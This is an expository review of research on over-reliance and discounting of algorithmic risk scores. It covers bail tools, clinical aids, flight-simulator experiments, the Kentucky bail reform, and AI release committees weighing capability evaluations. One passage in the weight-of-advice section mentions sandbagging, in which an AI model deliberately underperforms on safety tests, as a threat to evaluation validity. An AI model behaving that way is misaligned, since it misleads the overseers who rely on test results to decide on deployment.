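# Over-reliance on algorithmic risk scores in high-stakes deployment decisions

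## What a risk score adds to a decision, and how over-reliance is measured

A risk score is a number or category, produced by a fixed procedure, that estimates how likely or how severe a harm is. Judges see risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, and radiologists see them for scans. Managers at AI companies see test results that bear on whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Over-reliance means giving a score more weight than its accuracy in the case at hand warrants, and discounting means giving it less. Most research on these two errors concerns judges, clinicians and machine operators. AI companies face a similar choice when they decide whether to release a model, but researchers have had far less opportunity to observe those decisions.

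### The estimate, the cut-off and the recommendation

Suppose a man's blood test for prostate cancer comes back raised. Few men with such a result have high-grade cancer, the form worth catching early, and finding out requires a biopsy, which is invasive and painful and carries a risk of sepsis. A statistical model puts this man's chance of high-grade cancer at 40%. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, point out that nobody could use the model to decide anything without knowing whether 40% was high or low. The doctor therefore also needs a cut-off. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a cut-off of 10%, and so would biopsy this man.

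The 40% is an estimate of the patient's risk, and biopsy results from many similar men can show whether such estimates are accurate. The 10% cut-off reflects how much worse the doctor and patient consider a missed cancer than a needless biopsy. The recommendation to do the biopsy depends on both. A father of young children may want a cut-off well under 10%, and an older man who dreads medical procedures may want one nearer 20%. Two doctors can therefore agree that a patient's risk is 12% and make opposite decisions, without either of them having over-relied on the model or discounted it.

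The cut-off follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Take a decision to release something, whether a defendant or an AI model. Let L be the cost of a release that does harm, D the cost of a needless delay, and p the probability of harm. Releasing has an expected cost of pL. Holding back has an expected cost of (1 − p)D, since the delay is needless only when the release would have been harmless. Holding back is the cheaper choice when

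pL > (1 − p)D, which rearranges to p > D/(D + L).

If L is 99 times D, the cut-off is 1/100, or 1%. By the same formula, the doctor's 10% implies that missing a high-grade cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Only the ratio of L to D matters, so nobody has to put a dollar value on either mistake. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, and points out that it can be right to act as if the less likely outcome were true. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

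The formula changes when holding back does damage in every case. Jail hurts a detained person whether or not that person would have committed a crime, so for bail the expected harm from holding back is D, and the cut-off becomes D/L. When L is 99 times D, this raises the cut-off only from 1% to 1.01%, but the change is large when D and L are close. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, asked people to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime, and the median respondent rated a month in jail as bad as an aggravated assault. On those values D/L is 1, and a court would have to be virtually certain of preventing an assault before jailing someone for a month. Yet in studies of one widely used tool, defendants in the highest risk group had only a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to detain forty of them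 to prevent one offence, and a judge who accepted all the scores could still release the whole group.

One can dispute the survey, since many people think an arrested person's suffering should count for less than a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson find that view hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. But anyone who uses that view to justify detaining the 2.5% group has to believe that a violent offence is at least forty times as bad as a month in jail. A better risk score would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about where to set the cut-off.

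For AI models, L can be enormous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. If, for illustration, the harm (L) is 200 billion dollars and the needless delay (D) is 2 billion, the cut-off is just under 1%. It is hard to see how any test could measure p precisely enough to show whether it is above or below such a cut-off. The cut-off also depends on whose losses are counted. A company bears much of D itself, while most of L would fall on other people, so a company that counted only its own losses would arrive at a higher cut-off.

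In practice, someone has usually set the cut-off in advance and built it into a recommendation. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use at bail hearings, rates a defendant from 1 to 6 on the likelihood of missing court and, separately, on the likelihood of a new arrest. It also has a scale for violence. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), a national initiative, trains courts to use it. According to APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, the score alone does not direct a judge to release or detain anyone. Local officials design a grid that turns each pair of scores into a presumptive level of supervision, and their grids differ. The *Sample Release Matrix* from the Superior Court of Calaveras County and the county's Probation Department places a defendant who scores 4 on both six-point scales at the lowest of three levels. By their figures, such a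 defendant has a 73% chance of appearing in court and a 68% chance of staying free of arrest. The City of New Orleans's *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* places the same pair of scores at level 4 of 5.

The score's sponsors came to worry about how much the grid was adding. In 2018 they replaced an early version, which matched scores and charges to a recommended decision, with one meant only for people a judge has already decided to release. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* (Public Safety Assessment) now advises courts to leave detention out of the grid. A red box implies a recommendation even when none is written down, and the guide also advises against colouring any box orange or red, on the ground that the colours needlessly raise concern.

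### Weight of advice

To find out how far a score moves someone, an experimenter can ask for an estimate, show the score, and ask again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person then covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a judge first puts a defendant's chance of rearrest at 20%, sees a score of 60%, and settles on 50%. The judge has moved 30 of the 40 points between the first estimate and the score, so the weight on the score is 0.75. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the score and 1 if the judge adopts it. It is undefined when the score matches the first estimate, because the calculation would divide by zero. The measure also requires a first estimate, which few courts or hospitals ask anyone to write down before looking at the score.

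Much of the early work with this measure used advice from other people. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that respondents tended to weight their own opinion more heavily than the adviser's. Whether that is a mistake depends on who knows more.

Let the person's error have variance A and the score's error have variance B, and suppose that both estimates are unbiased (right on average) and that their errors are independent. If the person gives the score weight w, the variance of the final estimate's error is (1 − w)²A + w²B. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

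w = A/(A + B).

The best weight on the score is the person's error variance divided by the sum of the person's and the score's error variances, so the score should count more when the person is less reliable.

If the judge's estimates have a standard error of 10 percentage points and the score's have a standard error of 5, the variances are 100 and 25, and the best weight on the score is 100/125, or 0.8. The judge, who gives it a weight of 0.75, is discounting it very slightly. But if the defendant belongs to a group for which the score's standard error is 20 points, the best weight drops to 100/500, or 0.2, and a weight of 0.75 is heavy over-reliance.

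| Standard error of the score | Best weight | Final estimate at the best weight | Standard error at the best weight | Standard error at weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.8 | 52% | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 20 points | 0.2 | 28% | 8.9 points | 15.2 points |

With the accurate score, the judge's small departure from the best weight barely reduces accuracy. With the inaccurate score, the judge's estimate has a standard error of about 15 points, compared with 10 for a judge who never saw the score. The effect on the decision again depends on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 40%, a judge who moves to 50% when the evidence supports 28% detains the defendant instead of releasing them. At a cut-off of 10%, the judge would have detained the defendant on the first estimate anyway.

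Independence is a strong assumption because people and scores often draw on the same records. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight rises to 1 in the first case and falls to 0 in the second, so the judge should use only the more accurate estimate.

Bias is a worse problem, since no choice of weight removes an error that always runs in one direction. Vickers and colleagues illustrate this by dividing every prediction from the prostate model by ten. The model still ranks patients in the same order, and a common measure of its accuracy does not change, but a man whose risk is 40% now hears that it is 4% and skips the biopsy. A similar bias can arise in AI testing when a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a threat to the validity of its evaluations, and plans to find ways of testing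 that overcome it or to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

All of this depends on the score's error on the kind of case at hand, which the person using it may not know. Where researchers developed the Public Safety Assessment, defendants with the lowest scores succeeded about 90% of the time. A county that adopts it does not know its own rate until it has used the score for a while and analysed the results. APPR cautions that for defendants charged with domestic violence or sex offences, the score predicts only the general likelihood of a new offence or a violent one. It does not measure how likely a defendant is to repeat the particular offence, which a judge may want to know.

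### Why agreement is a poor measure

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have a record of both the recommendation and the decision, so they report how often the two agreed. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) reports this rate for 8,486 bail cases in a large county in the southeastern United States. Judges followed the recommendation of pretrial staff in 53% of them. This does not necessarily mean that judges often discounted the score, because staff had recommended detention for 78% of defendants even though the county's grid contained no recommendation to detain anyone. In most of the disagreements (3,635 cases), the judge released a person whom staff wanted held, so the judges may well have been closer to the score than the staff were. The agreement rate does not show whether they were, and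 even a rate of 95% would not have shown good judgement.

A common definition of appropriate reliance on yes-or-no advice is accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this definition judges people by hindsight. If a score is right nine times in ten, and nothing in the file shows which cases it gets wrong, someone who always follows it will be wrong a tenth of the time. The common definition counts each of those errors as over-reliance, even though no better policy was available.

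An alternative measure uses the cases in which the person disagrees with the machine's advice, because following advice the person already agrees with doesn't show reliance on it. The reliance level is the probability that the person follows the machine's advice in those cases. The right level is that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it as well as possible. A person over-relies if their level is higher than this, and under-relies, or discounts the advice, if it is lower.

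A person can rely on a score as often as they should and still decide badly. Suppose a doctor and a score disagree about 100 scans, the score is right on 70 of them, and the scans contain enough detail for an ideal reader to tell which 70. The ideal reader follows the score on those 70 and gets all 100 right. The doctor also follows it 70 times, but chooses those cases at random. She will be right about 58 times, 49 by following a correct score and 9 by overruling a wrong one. If she had always followed the score without looking at the scans, she would have been right 70 times. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss, and they separate it from reliance loss, which is the loss from following the score too often or too seldom. The two probably need different remedies, since telling the doctor to trust the score less would not help her spot its mistakes.

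Measuring whether people rely on advice appropriately requires cases with good advice, cases with bad advice, and someone who knows which are which. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that past experimenters have often recorded reliance on good and bad advice separately. The literature is still small. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and only 22 of 729 search results met their criteria. The participants were novices in 20 of those 22, so the experiments provide little support for conclusions about experienced professionals, and even less for conclusions about senior managers deciding whether to launch a product.

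### Habits of mind, and missing outcomes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its lack of an alarm, instead of checking for oneself. *Summary of "AI Safety and Automation Bias"*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes cases in which people favour the system's suggestion despite contradictory information. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. A doctor makes an error of commission by ordering a biopsy because the software marked a harmless shadow, and an error of omission by passing over a visible tumour that the software left unmarked. An AI company can also make an error of omission if it takes clean test results as evidence of safety when none of the tests covered the danger in question.

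Over-reliance has causes other than automation bias. An official who checks a score's published accuracy and weights the score accordingly will still over-rely on it if it is less accurate locally.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Laboratory experiments have produced both tendencies, sometimes with only small changes in the set-up. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experimental economics, concludes that people neither always distrust algorithms nor always defer to them. He adds that some refusals rest on principle, such as the view that a machine should not decide certain things about a person, and it would be a mistake to count those as misjudgments of accuracy.

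Selective feedback makes it hard for people to correct either tendency with experience, because they learn the outcomes only of cases in which they took one particular action. The UNM Institute for Social Research's *Bernalillo County Public Safety Assessment Review* notes that only released defendants "have exposure to fail or succeed". A judge who detains everyone with a score of 6 never finds out how many of them would have stayed out of trouble, and so cannot learn the score's error for that group, which determines how much weight the score should get. The only mistakes that come to light are releases that went badly. A released defendant's violent crime may be reported in the newspapers, but no statistics count the detained defendants who would have gone back to work without incident. An AI company that holds back a model likewise does not learn what the model would have done in public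 use.

### Release committees

A release committee is the group of people in an AI company who review test results and recommend or decide whether a model is deployed. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Senior management can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The central evidence is a set of capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause serious harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. The group also reviews reports on how well the company's safeguards work and assesses the risk that remains, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cited expert assessments as well as internal evaluations when it announced that the company could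 not rule out the highest level of hacking ability in a forthcoming model. None of this evidence gives a probability of harm, whereas a bail score at least comes with a record of how often earlier defendants with the same score were arrested again. If a test shows that a model completes 80% of a set of hacking exercises, someone still has to estimate p, the probability of harm, by judging how well the exercises resemble real targets, how many people would try to misuse the model, and how often the safeguards would stop them.

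## Laboratory experiments on following and discounting automated advice

Laboratory experimenters can decide when automated advice will be wrong and compare people who receive it with people who do not. Courts and hospitals rarely allow either. Psychologists have produced both over-reliance and discounting in the laboratory, and the differences between their experimental set-ups explain a good deal about when to expect each.

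### Missed events and wrong prompts

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, counted the mistakes people made on a flight simulator with and without a computer to help them watch the instruments. Each of 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, the student had to press the right button. For half the students, a computer announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the computer sometimes failed and that the gauges and map never did.

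Students faced 100 events over about an hour of flying. The computer was silent on six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the computer missed 41% of the events on which it was silent (errors of omission), while students without it missed only 3% of them. Students with the computer also followed 65% of its wrong instructions (errors of commission), although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

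The computer still helped on balance. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same research, gives the average number of correct responses:

| Events | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the computer was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students gained about 11 correct responses where the computer worked and lost about 6 where it failed. If they had relied just as much on a computer that failed on about 20 events in 100, the net benefit would have disappeared. An average like the one in the bottom row can therefore look reassuring even when people miss about two-fifths of the events that the machine misses, and it should not reassure anyone if those events are the dangerous ones.

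On average, the students thought the computer failed to announce about 19% of events, when the true figure was 6%, so overrating the computer doesn't seem to explain why they followed its wrong instructions. A better clue is that students who felt more strongly that the computer let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). But they answered that question after the flights, so the feeling may have resulted from how they had behaved.

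In a further experiment with 144 students, some flew alone and others had a co-pilot who shared the job of watching the instruments. Participants followed an average of 3.25 out of 6 wrong instructions, and Skitka found no significant difference between individuals and pairs. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to work through, so the experiment did not test the effect of a second person whose only job was to check.

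Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes a simulation in which a cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their actions contradicted these answers, though shutting down on weak evidence could be defended because a fire is much worse than losing one engine. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that pilots were also likely to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there, which makes it hard to measure how much people relied on a machine by asking them.

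### After people see an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies, with 2,367 participants, in which people made the opposite mistake and relied too little on an algorithm. In the first, 361 people played the part of a business school's admissions officer and predicted how real students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants began by watching the model make 15 predictions and learning the true result each time. Others made 15 predictions themselves, a third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten new students.

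The model's average error was 22 percentiles, compared with 27 for the participants. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had also seen their own errors. The result held when people chose between the model and another participant. It also held when the task was to rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions had seen the model do better. In one of the two airline studies, however, the drop in choosing the model among these people was small enough to be due to chance.

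Seeing the model's mistakes seems to have lowered participants' confidence in it more than seeing their own mistakes lowered their confidence in themselves. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.0 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. People who had seen only their own results were only slightly less confident in their own predictions (2.5) than people who had seen none (2.7).

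Some of this loss of confidence was justified. In the largest study, participants who had not seen the model's results expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. Those who had seen its results expected about 15, which was still far too high. Their mistake was in how they compared the model with people, who ranked only 2 states exactly right. A model that falls short of expectations may still be the best forecaster available. Even among participants who believed the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen its results bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not. The eight-point drop is a real effect, but most of these participants still bet on the model, so it does not amount to a general refusal to use algorithms.

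Dietvorst has since offered a different explanation. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggests that people like the variability of human forecasts and will accept a higher chance of a very bad forecast in exchange for a higher chance of a very good one. This is hard to reconcile with the 2015 data, in which participants thought the model was more likely than a person to be exactly right. They may have been hoping for a forecast that was very good but not exact.

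### Before people see it err

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people relied more on advice when they were told it came from an algorithm than when they were told it came from other people. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the same estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and guessed again. Half of them read that the estimate came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The average weight of advice, which measures how far people moved from their first guess toward the estimate (1 means they adopted it fully), was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people.

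The pattern held when participants forecast the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how much a stranger would like a possible date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list on judgment research, to predict the dating result. On average, the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

"Appreciation" is a generous word for a weight of 0.45. Another of the experiments had 671 participants and a clearer standard. One group received the guess of a single other person, and the other group received an algorithm's average of 314 people's guesses. Suppose that each guess has an error variance of A and that the errors are independent. The average then has an error variance of A/314, and by the formula A/(A + B) the best weight on it is

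A/(A + A/314) = 314/315,

or almost exactly 1. The best weight on the single person's guess is 1/2. Participants gave the algorithm 0.34 and the person 0.24. They preferred the algorithm, and they also fell further short of the weight it deserved. An error that everyone shared, such as a tendency to guess too low, would not rescue them, because it would be in their own guess as well.

Logg's and Dietvorst's results conflict less than the titles of their papers suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and Dietvorst's participants who had seen no earlier results either preferred the model or were about evenly split. The two teams therefore roughly agree on how people behave before they see any errors. People's choices also depend on what the algorithm is compared with. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing a track record, 88% of participants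 chose the algorithm's estimate over another person's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is probably overconfidence, which would also make people discount a human adviser.

Results also depend on how the question is asked. A person who moves 45% of the way to the algorithm's estimate counts as appreciative in Logg's experiments, but the same person, forced to bet on one estimate or the other, might well choose their own. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people divide about equally when they simply choose between a human and an algorithm, without making a forecast, and that a significant number move towards the algorithm after learning something about it.

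Skitka's students fit this picture because they were less likely to discover the computer's mistakes. Dietvorst's participants saw the true answer after every prediction, so they could not avoid noticing errors. The students had to check the gauges to find errors, and having the computer gave them a reason not to. People who rarely check a machine are unlikely to notice its errors, so they have little reason to stop trusting it.

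Logg and colleagues gave 301 online workers and 70 American national security professionals the same four questions, including whether Britain would trigger its departure from the European Union by July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether from people or an algorithm. Among participants who received the algorithm's advice, the professionals were less accurate than the online workers. But this comparison rests on three forecasts, too few to show that experts are generally wrong to resist such advice. In one of the three, the advice gave a 12% chance to an event that then happened.

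### People who cannot tell when the score is wrong

Neither weighing an algorithm's advice nor choosing whether to use it tells us whether people can pick out its mistakes. Ben Green and Yiling Chen, computer scientists at Harvard, examined this with risk scores like those in American bail courts. In Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, 554 online workers each read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each would be arrested or miss court if released. Some of them also saw a risk score. The pay for each prediction depended on

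1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant was arrested or missed court and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 40% earns 0.84 for a defendant who stays out of trouble and 0.64 for one who does not. The rule rewards people for reporting the probability they really believe.

Participants without the score averaged 0.756 and those with it averaged 0.786, but the score alone would have earned 0.807. Fewer than a quarter of the participants who saw the score did better than they would have by copying it. Its average influence was 0.61 on a measure similar to the weight of advice. More confident participants did slightly worse, and participants' ratings of the score's accuracy had no detectable relation to how accurate it was on their 25 cases.

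This last result is less damning than it sounds, because participants never learned what the defendants went on to do, so they couldn't tell if the scores they saw were unusually accurate. The second experiment, reported by Green and Chen in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, partly addresses this. In it, 1,156 participants predicted defendants' behaviour and 732 predicted whether borrowers would default, with 40 cases each. One group worked without a score, and five others saw it presented in different ways. One of those five learned the true outcome after every case, but its members were no better at judging the score's accuracy.

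Green and Chen also tested whether people relied more on the score when its prediction was more accurate. They tested five ways of showing the score in each of two tasks, which made ten groups. People relied more on accurate predictions in only one group, which predicted loan defaults with an explanation of the score. In three of the bail groups, people relied less on the score when it was more accurate, and in the remaining six groups there was no clear relation.

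Whether this was a failure depends on what an ideal decision-maker could have done. Guo and colleagues' objection to judging reliance by hindsight applies here. The profiles contained the facts that the score already used, plus race and gender in the bail cases, so they probably gave participants little indication of when the score was wrong. If so, the best policy was to copy the score every time, and the participants' main error was discounting it. Green and Chen's results are evidence against the common assurance that a human in charge will catch a score's mistakes, but they are weaker evidence about a judge who knows something that the score leaves out.

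Learning the outcomes made predictions worse. In the bail task, people who saw the score and then the outcome averaged 0.751, compared with 0.774 for people who saw only the score and 0.750 for people who saw neither. After the first outcome, many participants shifted towards predictions of 0% or 100%, apparently because the outcomes were all yes or no. This shift lowers average earnings under the payment rule. For a defendant with a true risk of 30%, a prediction of 30% earns 0.79 on average and a prediction of 0% earns 0.70.

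### Following advice selectively, or by a fixed rule

The influence of a score can vary widely between cases around an average of 0.61. In Green and Chen's first experiment, a score higher than people's unaided estimates influenced them more when the defendant was Black (0.68) than when the defendant was white (0.54). In the second experiment, the corresponding figures were 0.50 and 0.12 among people who saw the score as a plain number. Part of the difference in the first experiment arose because participants also reacted strongly to prior convictions, which were already counted in the score and were more common among the Black defendants.

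Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, use the term "selective adherence" for following an algorithm's advice when it matches a stereotype and disregarding it when it does not. This behavior may be hard to detect, because every harsh decision has a score to support it and the overall rate of agreement with the scores could look normal.

People can also go wrong by treating all cases alike. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-algorithm collaboration with private information*, describe what they call naive advice-weighting, in which people give an algorithm much the same weight whatever they privately know. To see the cost, suppose that a score has a standard error of 10 percentage points. In half of a judge's cases the judge knows little and has a standard error of 20 points. In the other half the judge knows something important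 that the score omits, for instance that the defendant has just had a serious operation, and has a standard error of 5 points. Assuming independent errors, the formula gives these weights:

| The judge's knowledge | Best weight on the score | Standard error at the best weight | Standard error at a constant weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little beyond the file | 0.8 | 8.9 points | 11.2 points |
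| An important fact that the score omits | 0.2 | 4.5 points | 5.6 points |

A judge who always gives the score a weight of 0.5 discounts it in the first kind of case and over-relies on it in the second, where ignoring it would have been better because the judge's unaided error was only 5 points. The two best weights average 0.5, so a researcher who looked only at the judge's average weight would conclude that nothing was wrong. Telling this judge to trust the score more, or less, would improve half of the decisions and harm the other half.

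### Time pressure

A person in a hurry has less time to check a machine's output, which can lead to over-reliance. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies and listed time constraints, workload and task complexity among the conditions that influence automation bias, reasoning that all of them strain people's attention. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, say much the same about time pressure, but they take the point from Goddard's review, so their paper does not add independent support.

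But greater reliance under time pressure is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose a doctor with plenty of time is as accurate as the score, each with a standard error of 10 points. The best weight on the score is 0.5. If hurrying doubles the doctor's standard error to 20 points while the score's stays the same, the best weight rises to 0.8. A doctor who moves from 0.5 to 0.8 has adjusted perfectly, although they would follow wrong advice more often. To distinguish this adjustment from over-reliance, an experimenter has to vary the time limit and the quality of the advice independently, and also measure how well people do under the same time limit without advice.

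The effect of a time limit probably depends on which step it cuts short. People may adopt the score if they have no time to form an opinion, but they will ignore it if they have no time to read it. If they have time to read the advice but not to verify it, they will probably make the kind of error that Skitka's students made. Those students had ten seconds to respond before a gauge returned to normal. Because this deadline was the same with and without the computer, it cannot explain the difference between the groups, and the experiment does not show whether more time would have reduced the errors.

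Being busy may not be the main cause of automation bias. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, who found the bias even among people with a single task. It depended less on the number of tasks than on mental load, especially how hard it was to verify that the machine was right. More time will not help people much if they have no practical way to check.

### What the reviews add up to

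Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations of an AI system's output often make the system more acceptable to users without making decisions more accurate. Very technical or overly simple explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

The review's selection criteria limit what it can show about the balance between over-reliance and discounting. It included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, so it was likely to leave out experiments designed to detect discounting. It also excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work, including the first of Green and Chen's experiments.

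Goddard and colleagues' pooled estimate is that wrong advice from a clinical decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Read as a relative increase, this means that wrong advice would raise an error rate of, for example, 10% to 12.6%. The effect is much smaller than in Skitka's experiment, where students with the computer missed more than ten times as many of the events it failed to announce as students without it. One likely reason is that the students' gauges made the right answer plain, so they made almost no errors unaided, whereas clinical cases are often difficult and doctors get many of them wrong on their own.

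The 26% figure applies only when the advice is wrong, and Goddard and colleagues note that most research finds clinicians perform better overall with these aids. Whether an aid does more good than harm therefore depends on how often it is wrong, as in the flight simulator, and on how serious its errors are. The figure also comes from a 2011 review, which predates most AI systems now in hospitals.

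### Students, small bonuses and a single sitting

Most of these participants were students or online workers, and novices also dominated the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The few comparisons above give mixed results on whether experts make the same errors to a lesser degree. Pilots acted on a false fire alarm, while national security professionals discounted nearly all the advice they received. This difference may come from their work, since pilots train with their instruments and depend on them every day, while professional forecasters are used to making the final judgment themselves.

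The stakes were also low. In Dietvorst's first study, betting on oneself instead of the model cost the average participant 40 cents. Green and Chen's participants could earn a bonus of up to $2, and their answers did not affect whether anyone went to jail. Higher stakes might make people check more carefully, or they might make people rely more on the score, since a bad decision is easier to defend if an official tool recommended it. We can't tell which from these experiments. Green and Chen's participants also made predictions rather than decisions, and the two researchers later studied whether a score changes how much importance people attach to risk.

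Dietvorst's participants learned the actual outcome immediately after every case. A judge may wait months to learn whether a defendant offended, and learns this only about defendants who were free to offend. Green and Chen likewise could score a prediction only if they knew what the defendant had done, so they used only defendants whom courts had released. Their experiments therefore excluded the people whom judges had considered too dangerous to release, about whom a score might matter most.

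Nearly all the experiments were also short. Participants made between one and 40 predictions, usually in a single sitting, and even the flight task lasted little more than an hour. People who use a score for years may come to check it less because it is usually right, or may stop using it after a few memorable failures. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) identified 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them medical. Only 51 addressed the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the tool.

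The immediate effect of a tool is the change it makes the first time a person uses it. The habituation effect is the further change from having used it all along. The sum of these two is the global effect, the difference between always having the tool and never having it. The skilling effect is the difference in performance without the tool between people who have grown used to it and people who never had it.

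Suppose doctors diagnose 80% of cases correctly without a tool and 86% when they first use it, an immediate effect of +6 points. After a year of using it they have grown careless and get 83%, which is a habituation effect of −3 points from the 86% and a global effect of +3 from the original 80%. Without the tool they now get only 77%, a skilling effect of −3. An hour-long laboratory experiment would measure something close to the immediate effect of +6.

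A longer trial can also mislead. Many trials randomly choose the cases in which doctors see the tool's advice. If the doctors' habits change as much under this partial use as under full use, by the end of the year they get 83% of cases right with the advice and 77% without it. The measured benefit is 6 points, twice the true figure, because using the tool has made the doctors worse at the cases they judge without it. Wang and Baiocchi propose keeping some people on the tool and others off it throughout, and having the rest start or stop at staggered times, so that researchers can estimate each of the four effects separately.

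## Kentucky bail judges: the same scores with a recommendation added

Courts usually introduce a risk score and a recommendation at the same time, so it is hard to know which one caused any change in judges' decisions. But Kentucky judges already had access to scores in June 2011, when the state legislature added a recommendation for some defendants but not others.

### A few minutes on the telephone

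After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviews the defendant and calculates a risk score. Within 24 hours of booking, the officer phones a judge and describes the charges and the incident. The judge then sets bail in a few minutes. The defendant is not on the call, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charges. The judge mainly decides whether to require money bail, a sum that the defendant must post to leave jail. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so a defendant who cannot raise the money cannot use a bail agent.

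*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the score that Kentucky used at the time, a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions that predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested before trial. The answers added up to a total between 0 and 24, with 7 points for a new charge while another case was pending and 1 point for a previous felony conviction. Officers told judges only the risk level, which was low for totals of 0 to 5, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 or more.

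Under the new law, House Bill 463, judges received a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. They received none for high-risk defendants, and the scoring method did not change. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The legislature asked judges to be much more lenient than they had been. About 90% of cases fell into the low or moderate groups, yet judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of all cases. To match that practice, the recommendation would have had to cover only scores below 4, instead of scores below 14. The score itself provided no basis for choosing between the two cut-offs. The legislature chose 14 after the incarcerated population had grown considerably over a decade.

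### Comparing defendants on either side of the line

Albright studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, while the scoring formula stayed the same. Before the law, judges released 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards that rate rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, an increase of roughly half. High-risk defendants serve as the comparison group because the recommendation did not apply to them, but any unrelated shift toward leniency that summer should have benefited them too.

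This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups' rates would have moved in parallel without the recommendation. They did move in parallel before the law, but Kentucky had revised the formula in March, so the check covers less than three months. The bill, about 150 pages long, also made other changes. For example, it required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. This could have changed the mix of people in jail, so Albright left those offences out.

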